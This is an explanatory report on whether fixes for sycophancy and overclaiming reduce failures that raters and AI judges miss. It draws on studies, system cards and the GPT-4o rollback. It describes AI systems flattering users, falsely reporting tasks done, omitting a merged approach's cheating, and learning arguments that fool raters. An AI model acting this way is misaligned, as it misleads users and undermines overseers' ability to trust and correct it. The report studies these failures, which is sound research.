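# Testing whether honesty fixes work on failures that training evaluators missed

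## What it means to fix a failure that evaluators missed

An honesty fix is a change to a language model's training, data or prompting meant to reduce sycophancy or overclaiming. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. Overclaiming is reporting more success, certainty or completeness than the work supports. Developers mostly judge such a fix by ratings from people or from software that imitates or replaces them, and similar ratings usually shaped the model during training. These training evaluators miss some failures. If they tend to approve a certain kind of false answer, a fix may raise the scores they give while leaving that kind of answer in place or making it more common.

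### The two failures

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a short exchange with GPT-4 that shows a simple case of sycophancy. The user asked which country produced the most rice in 2020, and the model correctly answered China. The user replied that this did not seem right and asked whether the model was sure. The model apologised and changed its answer to India, although the user had offered no evidence.

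A model should agree with a user who is right, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as a fault, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that needs correcting or qualifying.

Overclaiming is easiest to see in coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run commands with little supervision. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a logged session in which a user asked an agent to update a pull request (a proposed change to a shared code base). The agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had taken every step it listed, but it had uploaded to the wrong repository, so the pull request had not changed and the task was not done. In the paper's separate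 sample of 435 work reports, 37.24% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, use a narrower test, in which an agent overclaims when its final report contradicts the record of its own actions, for instance when it claims to have read a file it never opened. Their prompts contain no opinion for the agent to echo, which separates the behaviour from sycophancy.

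### How training on ratings works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the training loop. Developers start with a model that has already learned to predict text and imitate good responses. They give it a prompt, rate its responses using a set of reward signals, and update it to make the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely.

People cannot rate every response in such a loop, so developers usually train a reward model to predict their judgments. Raters choose between two responses to the same prompt. The reward model gives each response y a score r(y), and training adjusts the scores so that their differences predict the raters' choices. In the common Bradley–Terry form, the probability that raters prefer y to y′ is σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a two-point lead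 for y gives about 88%.

Optimisation comes next. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback) in which training maximises the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The solution has a simple form:

new probability of y ∝ old probability of y × e^(βr(y)),

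where β measures how hard the training pushes. A behaviour becomes more frequent on a given prompt exactly when, among the responses the old model might have given, it goes together with a higher value of e^(βr). Truth appears nowhere in the formula. It can only get in through the ratings.

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour sycophantic responses. For each question, they generated 64 responses that endorsed a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of questions. The researchers then drew several answers per question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of draws grew, sycophancy rose on the questions where endorsing responses had scored higher and fell on the others.

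It is less clear than it once seemed how far human raters are to blame. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred, and OpenAI reports that thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from users can favour agreeable answers. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who graded three large preference datasets, found only a weak preference for agreeable responses. Raters chose the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the gap was often largest where the user was right. On false moral and interpersonal claims, the gap was 23.4 points in favour of the more agreeable response in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers, but 2.3 points against it in Community Alignment, which recruited annotators in five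 countries to capture diverse values. The results seem to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what instructions they are given.

The problem remains when an AI judge does the grading instead. In a training run on one small model, the same researchers found that grading instructions stressing values such as supportiveness and empathy produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than instructions suppressing those values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked values likely to show one.

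### Why evaluators miss errors

Evaluators approve some wrong answers because they like being agreed with, and others because they cannot see the error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates three things: whether an output is correct, whether a person with limited time rates it correct, and the automatic reward that stands in for that person's rating during training. Raters in the study had three minutes to judge an answer about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and ten minutes to judge a program. In a pilot, raters checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own, while the benchmark that supplied the problems has about 34 tests for each. A program that breaks only on large or unusual inputs will pass the raters' simple tests but fail the benchmark's.

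Evaluators can also miss failures because they lack knowledge or access. Sharma and colleagues asked crowd workers without internet access to choose between a persuasive falsehood and a helpful correction. The workers mostly chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. A judge who reads only an agent's closing report has nothing to check it against. Yang and colleagues warn that an evaluator who gives credit for claimed success may reward the report instead of the work.

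### Visible and hidden failures

A little arithmetic makes the problem exact. Let F be the true failure rate, meaning the share of all outputs that are wrong or dishonest according to the gold label (the best available verdict, which may come from experts, exhaustive checks or the construction of the task). Let d be the detection rate, the share of those failures that the training evaluators catch under their normal conditions. Then:

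- visible failures = F × d
- hidden failures = F × (1 − d)

Evaluators report only the product F × d. It falls when the model fails less often, and it also falls when they catch less.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Raters catch 120 of the wrong answers and miss 80. Two candidate fixes give the results below. The last row assumes that raters never reject a correct answer.

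| | Before | Fix A | Fix B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 100 | 110 |
| Caught by raters (visible) | 120 | 60 | 20 |
| Missed by raters (hidden) | 80 | 40 | 90 |
| True failure rate F | 20% | 10% | 11% |
| Detection rate d | 60% | 60% | 18% |
| Missed-error rate, 1 − d | 40% | 40% | 82% |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 9.1% | 4.3% | 9.2% |

Raters see failures fall from 120 to 20 under fix B and to 60 under fix A, so B looks clearly better to them. But the failures they miss rise from 80 to 90 under B and fall to 40 under A. Fix B does reduce total errors, to 55% of their old number. Visible failures fall further, to a sixth of their old number, because the share of errors that raters detect also drops to about 30% of its old level (0.55 × 0.30 ≈ 1/6). Someone who relies on answers that raters have approved is no better off under fix B than before.

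Detection-independent progress is an improvement that also lowers the rate of hidden failures. Fix A achieves this, but fix B does not. The condition is F₁(1 − d₁) < F₀(1 − d₀), where 0 means before the fix and 1 means after. Detection can get worse without breaking this condition, as long as the missed-error rate, 1 − d, grows by a smaller factor than failures shrink. Fix A halves F, so d could fall from 60% to just above 20% and hidden failures would still decrease.

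The detection rate d depends on both the raters and the errors they see, so a fix that changes the errors can change d even if the same people work in the same way. It would therefore be a mistake to measure d once and reuse it. Wen and colleagues found that their raters approved a larger share of wrong answers after the model's training than before.

### Three ways a fix can act

A fix may teach the model to be honest in general, so that it corrects a mistaken user or admits unfinished work whether or not an evaluator would have noticed a failure to do so. Fix A fits this pattern because it reduces visible and hidden failures by the same proportion. In practice the proportions need not match exactly, but hidden failures have to fall.

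A fix may instead remove only the recognisable forms. For example, fix C might turn 100 of the 120 visible failures into correct answers and leave all 80 hidden ones unchanged. That would leave 100 wrong answers, the same total as under fix A, but raters would catch 20 and miss 80. Even a perfect measurement of F would not distinguish A from C, and the raters would prefer C.

Fix C makes rating-based training look better than it is at handling failures that evaluators miss. We can apply the formula of Shapira and colleagues to the starting figures, assuming for simplicity that every question has the same mix of possible answers and that approved answers score 1 and rejected answers 0. The correct 80% and the wrong but approved 8% then get the same multiplier. Under strong optimisation, the rejected 12%, which are the visible failures, disappear, and the other two groups grow in proportion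 to 90.9% correct answers and 9.1% hidden failures. Total errors fall from 20% to 9.1%, but hidden failures rise from 8% to 9.1%, even though the model has learned no new way to fool evaluators.

Current systems show signs of such partial repair. OpenAI's o3 model made false claims about its own actions. OpenAI blamed graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, and it responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. Smyth and colleagues tested three GPT-5.6 models released after that intervention. When these models had not opened every file in a review, they claimed a complete review in 48.4% of runs, and in 93.6% they either claimed one or did not mention the gap. These tasks were tedious but feasible, unlike the impossible ones used in the fix. Without a score for o3 on the same tasks, we can't tell whether the fix was narrow or later training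 eroded it.

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post from Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt expects this split to last. He has used two Claude models heavily and reports that the apparent quality of their output is improving faster than its actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check. He thinks the easily noticed problems will improve fairly quickly, but he is somewhat sceptical that commercial pressure alone will fix the ones that are hard to measure. These are one user's impressions, from tasks harder than most people set.

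At worst, a fix makes failures harder to recognise, as fix B does. A penalty on agreement could have this effect. Shapira and colleagues propose reducing the reward whenever a detector finds that a response endorses a user's false belief. They also warn that endorsement is often implicit or works through selective framing, that any practical detector will make systematic errors, and that optimisation may exploit those errors. A model might stop agreeing openly and instead mention only the evidence on the user's side, which the detector would record as an improvement. This could happen without any intention to deceive, because training reinforces whatever scores well.

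One fix can do all of these things at once, on different questions. The ten extra hidden failures under fix B are a net figure, so they could be ten visible errors that became subtler, or forty new hidden errors minus thirty that were corrected. Only a question-by-question comparison would show which.

### When the model does not know

Some wrong answers come from a lack of knowledge rather than dishonesty. Shapira and colleagues exclude these competence failures from their definition of sycophancy, since the user's opinion did not cause a mistake that the model also makes when the user has expressed no opinion. The usual check is to ask the question neutrally first. In one test, Sharma and colleagues used only poems that each assistant could attribute correctly, so ignorance could not explain why an assistant discussed a John Donne poem as Sylvia Plath's after the user had attributed it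 to her.

Overclaiming is less clear-cut. An agent's context contains a record of its own actions, but the agent may still not know what that record shows. Greenblatt found that a model which had reported a task as finished would typically admit, when he asked directly, that it had not followed all the instructions, which suggests it had the information at some level. He also says he often cannot tell whether a model believes the excuses it gives for stopping early.

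Innocent errors still count towards F, and towards hidden failures when evaluators approve them. They do the same damage to a user who relies on the answer. But an honesty fix cannot supply missing knowledge; at most it can get the model to express doubt where it has grounds for doubt. If 30 of the 80 hidden failures in the example were confident, innocent mistakes, a perfect honesty fix would not remove those 30, and it would be wrong to read them as concealment. Nor does a drop in hidden failures necessarily mean that a model has become more honest, because a new version that knows more will produce fewer of them even if it is just as ready as the old one to flatter a user or oversell its work.

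## What product evaluations show about an honesty fix

The first evidence about an honesty fix usually comes from checks that developers run on every new model. OpenAI, for example, scores each candidate for ChatGPT on fixed sets of prompts, has expert staff talk to it, and runs safety tests. It then runs an A/B test, giving the model to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of users still on the old model. After release, developers can also monitor live conversations automatically. Each of these checks can detect some honesty failures.

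| Instrument | Who or what gives the verdict | Failures it can register | How its failure count can fall while failures do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| User thumbs and A/B tests | The user who got the answer | Errors and flattery that the user notices and dislikes at the time | Answers become more agreeable, or errors harder to spot |
| Preference comparisons | A rater who reads two answers side by side | Faults that one answer has and the other lacks | Both answers share the fault |
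| AI judges | A model following written grading instructions | Faults that the instructions describe and the transcript shows | The style shifts to one that the judge tolerates |
| Monitors on live traffic | A model that scans conversations, sometimes with the written reasoning behind the answers | Answers that conflict with the reasoning or the recorded actions | The model writes down less of its reasoning |
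| Employee impressions | Staff who know how the model should behave | Odd behaviour that nobody thought to test for | The failure no longer turns up in the tasks that staff happen to try |

Each count is a product F × d, as defined in the previous section, so a before-and-after comparison gives (F₁/F₀) × (d₁/d₀). The instrument's own records cannot show whether the detection rate d stayed the same, because a missed failure is recorded the same way as a correct answer, as a thumbs-up, a pass or a conversation without a flag. A larger sample narrows the error bars around the product but doesn't separate the two factors. A second instrument helps only to the extent that it detects failures the first one misses.

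### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model for many ChatGPT users, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The update was not an honesty fix, but it went through the same checks as one would.

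According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The tests before launch gave little warning of sycophancy. The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the hands-on testers specifically flagged sycophancy, and some worried more about a change in tone and style. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but had not made that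 research part of the process. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI gave the good evaluation and A/B results more weight than the testers' vague unease, and launched the model.

OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

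The thumbs ratings were part of the reward in training and also one of the measures in the A/B test. A model that had learned to earn approval would score well on such a test for the same reason it had become sycophantic, and a bigger test would only have made the good result look more certain. Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first statement on the episode, in which the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

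But this failure was so obvious that two days of wide use exposed it, so it is better evidence of gaps in coverage than of errors that reviewers cannot recognise. OpenAI's remedies fit that diagnosis. It promised to add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when A/B results look good. A sycophancy test closes the gap in coverage, but a person or a model still has to grade the answers.

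### What users notice

Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Saboteurs*, tested whether people notice sycophancy while it is harming their work. Twenty-four students new to machine learning each debugged two faulty models, using a different chatbot for each. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received the same information about the user's misconceptions, but one validated them and the other corrected them. Participants performed significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot and spent more of their time following unhelpful advice.

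Seventeen of the 24 participants did not notice the sycophancy. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five saw other differences, such as formatting or depth of explanation. Ratings of helpfulness and reliability did not differ significantly. Some participants blamed themselves, including one who thought the session with the sycophantic chatbot had gone worse because of their uninformed questions.

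A thumbs button would probably have given the developer little information here. But participants did rate the corrective chatbot higher for alternative ideas, engagement, and how much they felt they had improved at the task. Asking users about results may therefore reveal differences that a satisfaction score misses. With only 24 participants, the study could also have missed moderate differences in the other ratings.

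People seem to react to some parts of sycophancy more than others. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) had 877 people read conversations between users and a chatbot and rate the chatbot's behaviour. The ratings fell into three groups: excitement, obsequiousness (such as excessive flattery) and uncritical agreement. People tended to view the chatbot favourably when they rated it as excited and unfavourably when they rated it as obsequious, while the results for uncritical agreement were mixed. A fix that removed the obsequiousness but kept the uncritical agreement could therefore please users without giving them more accurate answers.

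Users do seem to mind sycophancy when it is strong enough. In Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, on matters such as investment and public policy. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot. An ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For a version instructed to be more sycophantic, the gap was 59 points. Participants found this version less useful and less enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again.

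That result counts against the idea that user feedback always rewards more flattery. But the experiment tested an increase from the current level, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the amount of validation that users like best. If so, user feedback would stop a developer from going much above that level but would give it no reason to go below.

### How far judges and raters agree

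Developers who add a dedicated sycophancy test often use an AI judge to grade it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, show unusually clearly how this can go wrong. In their test, a simulated student states a misconception and an AI tutor replies. The student then pushes back by citing class notes, asking not to be told they are wrong, or using advanced jargon that does not apply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both acted as tutors, and both then judged whether each tutor's final reply gave in to the student.

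The two judges disagreed on 14.1% of GPT-5.2's replies and 9.3% of Claude's. The researchers read all 530 disputed replies and labelled 520 of them sycophantic. The split between the judges was lopsided:

| Tutor | Sycophantic, final label | Flagged by GPT-5.2 | Flagged by Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.2% | 0.0% | 14.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.0% | 5.3% | 13.9% |

By the final labels, the two tutors were equally sycophantic, but a developer with GPT-5.2 as its only judge would have concluded that one never gave in and that the other gave in about once in 20 replies. GPT-5.2 had the same instructions for both tutors, yet it detected none of one tutor's sycophantic replies and at most 38% of the other's (5.3 divided by 14.0). Favouritism towards its own replies can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.2 also passed most of Claude's sycophantic replies. Kasneci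 and Kasneci think the main reason is that GPT-5.2 has a higher threshold for deciding that a warm, hedged reply has abandoned the correction.

Judges can also agree and be wrong. The researchers audited 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and changed ten verdicts from pass to sycophantic. If that sample is typical, the overall rate is nearer 23% than 14%. The estimate is rough, since it rests on ten cases and on the judgement of the people who designed the test. But it shows how a disagreement rate can understate the problem, because it doesn't count failures that both judges miss.

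Human raters do not automatically provide a firmer standard. Keough (2026), in *The Granularity Gap*, audited 8,830 responses from eight variants of Google's Gemini models, using one of the eight, Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, as the main judge. Five people also rated 73 of the responses. The usual measure of agreement between raters is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

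A kappa of 0 means raters agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. On the responses that all five people rated, Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two raters, was 0.31. For pairs of raters, the average kappa was 0.52 on whether a response was sycophantic at all and 0.21 on how severe the sycophancy was on a five-point scale. Keough has withdrawn a figure of 0.71 from an earlier version because it could not be reproduced from the data.

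These numbers come from a weak panel, since Keough was one of the five raters and three others were from his family. He had also picked responses on which the AI judge's repeated votes varied, so agreement on ordinary responses may well be higher. The low agreement still matters for a developer who wants to choose between two versions of a fix based on small differences in human ratings.

The AI judge in the same audit looked much better, matching the human consensus on 96% of the 73 responses (kappa 0.78). But it missed three of the nine responses that the consensus labeled sycophantic. When failures are rare, a judge can miss a third of them and still have excellent overall agreement. The judge's three votes on each response nearly always matched (kappa 0.83), but this consistency doesn't show that the votes were right, because a judge can make the same error every time.

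Keough's audit also tested a simple honesty fix, an added instruction to put truth above agreement and explicitly challenge false premises. The average sycophancy score fell from 2.21 to 1.16, where 1 is the best possible, and a second judge from another company agreed with every pass-or-fail verdict on a subsample. This is good evidence that the models challenged users more openly, but weaker evidence that they misled users less, because the audit had no reference answers and the judge rated truthfulness from its own knowledge. Telling models to challenge false premises explicitly also produces wording that a judge can easily recognise.

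### Monitors and system cards

A monitor on live traffic covers what people really ask, so it avoids one weakness of a fixed test. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported deception in 4.8% of responses from its older model o3 and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses, on conversations representative of ChatGPT traffic. The lower figure could reflect less deception or a monitor that missed more of it. Suppose the monitor raised no false alarms and caught 80% of o3's deceptive responses, which would put o3's true rate at 6.0%. GPT-5's true rate would be 2.6% if the monitor also caught 80% of its deceptive responses, but 6.0%, the same as o3's, if it caught only 35%.

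More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, cover more kinds of misconduct, but AI models still make many of the judgments. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures "verbalized metagaming", in which the model reasons in its written chain of thought about how it will be graded or rewarded. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the chain of thought and decides whether this has happened. Gonzales (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that OpenAI acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than before. A lower rate of verbalized metagaming could therefore mean that the model thinks about its graders less often, or that it writes down less of this thinking.

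Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI revised it to clarify which alignment evaluations it had built after training. Training cannot have targeted those evaluations, because they did not yet exist. OpenAI also warned in the revision that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It was less careful in the launch announcement, where it called Astra its most aligned model and cited a test of whether models stray beyond an authorised target, which does not measure whether they report honestly.

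Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, from earlier in 2026, relied on an automated audit. According to the online summary *Honesty & Hallucinations*, the audit looked for important omissions, failure to disclose bad behaviour, deception of users and sycophancy. These categories match the failures in this report well. In a separate assessment of coding agents, described in *Section 4a* of the same summary, the model scored 10.0 out of 10 for honesty in one condition. A score at the top of the scale can't reflect further improvement, and it doesn't measure how many failures the scorer missed.

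### Seeming good and being good

High scores like this are compatible with the gap between the apparent and actual quality of models' work that Ryan Greenblatt reported in a Redwood Research post of April 2026. He believes that when tasks are hard to check, grading in training rewards work that looks successful. He thinks models therefore learn habits such as skipping the parts where a failure would be obvious and playing down problems in the write-up, and that these habits carry over into ordinary use. He calls this tendency "apparent-success-seeking" and suspects that it comes from a jumble of learned heuristics rather than deliberate sabotage.

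In one of his examples, several AI agents had worked in parallel to raise a score, and he asked another model to merge their approaches and describe the differences. The model did not mention that one approach scored high through blatant cheating, although it said so immediately when he asked. By then he had wasted time tuning the combined version.

Greenblatt finds that separate AI reviewers help, but less than one might hope. They often miss cheating unless their instructions describe the type to look for, and even then a persuasive write-up sometimes convinces them. Their ratings can also correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheat accomplish less but look better. A developer that used these ratings to choose between versions of a model might pick the worse one. Greenblatt estimates that checks he tailored himself resolved about 80% of one problem and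 50% of a related one.

Greenblatt's experience of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 was less favourable than the picture in their system cards. He attributes the difference partly to his unusual way of using the models and partly to Anthropic overfitting to its own metrics and its staff's experience. He also points out that fixed test sets become outdated, because misbehaviour is most common on tasks near the limit of what a model can do, and that limit changes as models improve. A new model may do well on last year's tasks because they are now easy for it, and still oversell its work on the tasks people now give it.

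He thinks there is about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will have virtually disappeared. Both forecasts assume tasks that are as hard for future models as his tasks are for current ones. He is fairly confident that models will stop quitting early without good reason, but much less sure that they will stop overselling. He also thinks similar problems will very likely persist on work that is very hard to check, where experts often disagree and no program can test the result.

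This evidence comes from one user's work, mainly with two models that Anthropic has since replaced. Greenblatt runs agents for long periods without supervision, which he says probably makes the problems more common and more visible. His work changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't compare the two models cleanly. He often can't tell whether a model was misbehaving or just not capable enough, and he can only report the failures he eventually found. He hasn't measured apparent or actual quality over time, so his claim about how fast one changes relative to the other is an impression, though he checks the work far more closely than most users do.

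### Will commercial pressure fix it?

The obvious reply to Greenblatt is that overselling is bad for business. If a coding agent wrongly declares a program finished, the program will eventually break in use, and the customer may complain or switch to a competitor. Rehani and colleagues likewise expect that companies may face legal and financial consequences as users lose confidence that AI is honest with them. A developer that wants to keep its customers therefore has a reason to look for failures that its raters missed.

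OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update within days of its release. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy, although they measured only the first reply. In their main experiment, the ordinary chatbot was measurably sycophantic but still made people 0.12 standard deviations more accurate on tasks with a right answer. So a product may have these failures and still be no worse than getting no advice.

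Honesty might also generalise, so that a model that learns to admit failures customers would have noticed may also admit those they would have missed. Greenblatt thinks that if companies come to rely on general methods of this kind, they could mostly or fully solve the problem, provided that the models are not secretly working against their developers.

He also describes how a company could satisfy its customers without any such transfer. It could pay for better labels on the tasks that matter most to its business, or focus on metrics that are easy to check. Performance on those tasks would improve, but work that is hard to grade would be little better than before.

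Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that when AI agents used in safety research are trained for human approval, their remaining errors are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. They accept that later work exposes such errors in most fields, though less well in psychology than in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test. In research on whether an advanced AI is safe, people could discover the errors only after someone had deployed the system.

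Much of the disagreement is about whether an honesty fix that works on failures customers discover also works on failures they never discover. Product data cannot show this because it leaves out the undiscovered failures. A company could see complaints fall and believe that its model had become more honest overall, even if the model had improved only on the failures customers discover.

### What delayed feedback can recover

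Late discoveries do add information that ratings at the time of use lack. How much they add depends on three further steps. A hidden failure has to cause a noticeable problem, the user has to trace the problem back to the model, and the user has to report it. If H is the number of hidden failures and s, a and r are the shares that pass each step, the developer hears about

H × s × a × r.

If half of the 80 hidden failures in the previous section's example cause a noticeable problem within a month, and users trace half of those to the model and report one in five of the ones they trace, the developer receives four reports. A fix might raise the number of hidden failures to 90 but make them subtler, so that only a quarter cause a noticeable problem within a month. At the same tracing and reporting rates, the expected number of reports falls to just over two. Complaints almost halve even though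 hidden failures increase, so a drop in complaints is ambiguous in the same way as the thumbs ratings.

The middle step is easy to overlook. The students in the study by Bo and colleagues who blamed their own questions for a poor session would have had nothing to report. Greenblatt once asked an agent to set up some new machines, and it reported that the job was done although the setup script had returned errors. He noticed a problem when he started using the machines, and the agent's answer to his question about it showed that it had detected the script's failure. Delayed feedback works best on failures like this one, which have a definite consequence and a single obvious source.

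A large user base also helps expose failures. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the rollback, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. With that many users, even a small reporting rate can reveal a new kind of failure within days. Developers can then write tests for it or train against it, which makes it a visible failure. The failures that remain hidden are those that nobody reported.

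A developer can improve on waiting for complaints by taking a random sample of approved answers and checking weeks later how they turned out. This doesn't rely on users to report errors, and for code or forecasts it may give a fair estimate of the missed-error rate. However, the model may have been replaced before the results arrive. For many other answers, no later event shows whether they were right. The failure of a business doesn't prove that an opinion of its plan was too flattering, since plenty of sound plans also fail, and a flawed research summary may never be read by anyone who can recognize the flaws. In such cases, the developer needs a judgment from someone who can establish the right answer independently.

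## Training experiments in which the true answer is known

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a model on tasks whose answers they know. They let a flawed evaluator supply the reward, but grade the model's outputs against the known answers. They can therefore measure the true failure rate F and the detection rate d separately, before and after training, whereas a product evaluation gives only F × d. But the experiments are artificial because the models are small by commercial standards, every task needs a checkable answer, and the evaluator is often a simple program.

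### Human raters before and after training

Wen and colleagues trained models on QuALITY, a benchmark of questions about long passages, and APPS, a benchmark of programming problems. They reduced each QuALITY question to two options, the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to pick one and argue for it. Several people working without a time limit had already established the correct answers. For APPS, a program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests.

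The starting models had about seven billion parameters each and had been trained to imitate good answers. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to raise a reward that stood in for human approval. On QuALITY they did this twice, once with a reward model trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages and once with a more general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. On APPS they rewarded the model for programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how raters in the pilot had checked programs. Passing these tests correlated with human verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as one person's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

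Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged answers to 250 questions from each benchmark. They had the same three- and ten-minute limits and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training. The correctness of the answers barely changed after training in any of the three runs, but the raters' verdicts did change.

| Training run | Missed-error rate, before → after | Share of all verdicts that were mistaken, before → after | Change in approval (points) |
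|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% | +6.0 |
| QuALITY, general reward model | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% | +9.4 |
| APPS | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% | +14.3 |

The researchers calculated missed-error rates using only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, roughly 100 per benchmark. Without this restriction, raters might have missed more errors after training because the model was failing different questions that were harder to judge. Questions on QuALITY had only two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong answer both times, and only a difference in its argument could have changed the raters' judgments.

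For the general reward model, the published figures are enough to work out what happened to hidden failures across all 250 questions. Approval rose by 9.4 percentage points, correctness fell by 1.8, and mistaken verdicts rose by 7.4. Let h be the change in hidden failures and w the change in correct answers that raters wrongly rejected, both as shares of all answers. Every mistaken verdict is one or the other, and raters approve more answers than are correct only to the extent that hidden failures outnumber wrongful rejections. So:

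- h + w = 7.4
- h − w = 9.4 + 1.8 = 11.2

This gives h = 9.3 and w = −1.9. Hidden failures rose by 9.3 points but total wrong answers rose by only 1.8, so visible failures must have fallen by 7.5. A developer relying on these raters would have recorded a clear improvement, although the model had become slightly less accurate.

The share of mistaken verdicts rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two QuALITY runs and for 90% in the APPS run, so a few gullible raters do not explain the result. The APPS result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049, against 0.003 for each QuALITY run) because it rests on ten people. The raters also did not try less hard when judging the trained model. They used their full three minutes on QuALITY answers from either version and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540).

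The raters' comments and the outputs suggest what training changed. Both models invented evidence, but the starting model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and that model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other. The trained model's arguments for wrong answers were more coherent. Its incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so raters had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, and raters easily found its error. The trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests but passed every test the raters wrote.

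Wen and colleagues also ran a control in which the reward was true correctness. Accuracy improved, and when people judged a subset of 160 questions, the missed-error rate rose much less than it had under the flawed rewards. This suggests that the larger increase came mainly from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the QuALITY result

A later critique by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the training code. They had set out to build on the experiment and became suspicious when the models they trained answered with the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

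The reward models received the question, the two options and the model's argument, but never the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right without being able to check it. The model in training saw only the first 482 tokens of each story, while the average passage has about 5,000. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened passages still contained enough information to settle the question. It judged that 88.6% of those in the training set and 86.4% of those in the validation set did not. A model in this position can seldom work out the right answer, and the easiest way for it to earn more reward is to argue better for a guess.

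The critics then repaired one of the three settings, QuALITY with the general reward model. They gave the full story to both models, switched to Llama-3.1-8B, which can read much longer texts, had the model reason before answering, and changed the reward model's instructions. In the original run, accuracy had stayed near the 50% expected from guessing. After these changes it rose to about 70%, and the reward went up because the answers got better.

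To separate these changes, the critics kept the new model and prompts but brought back the shortened passages. Accuracy fell to little better than guessing, so access to the story mattered a lot. In the original setting, accuracy had declined as the reward rose, but here it did not. That decline therefore depended on the older model or its prompts as well as on the missing text.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the reward models deliberately, to simulate supervision by people who lack the time to check a long article. They had never instructed the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception, so they maintained that its effect on human raters was unintended. They also pointed out that popular training software often truncates text, but agreed that leading companies could afford to avoid this.

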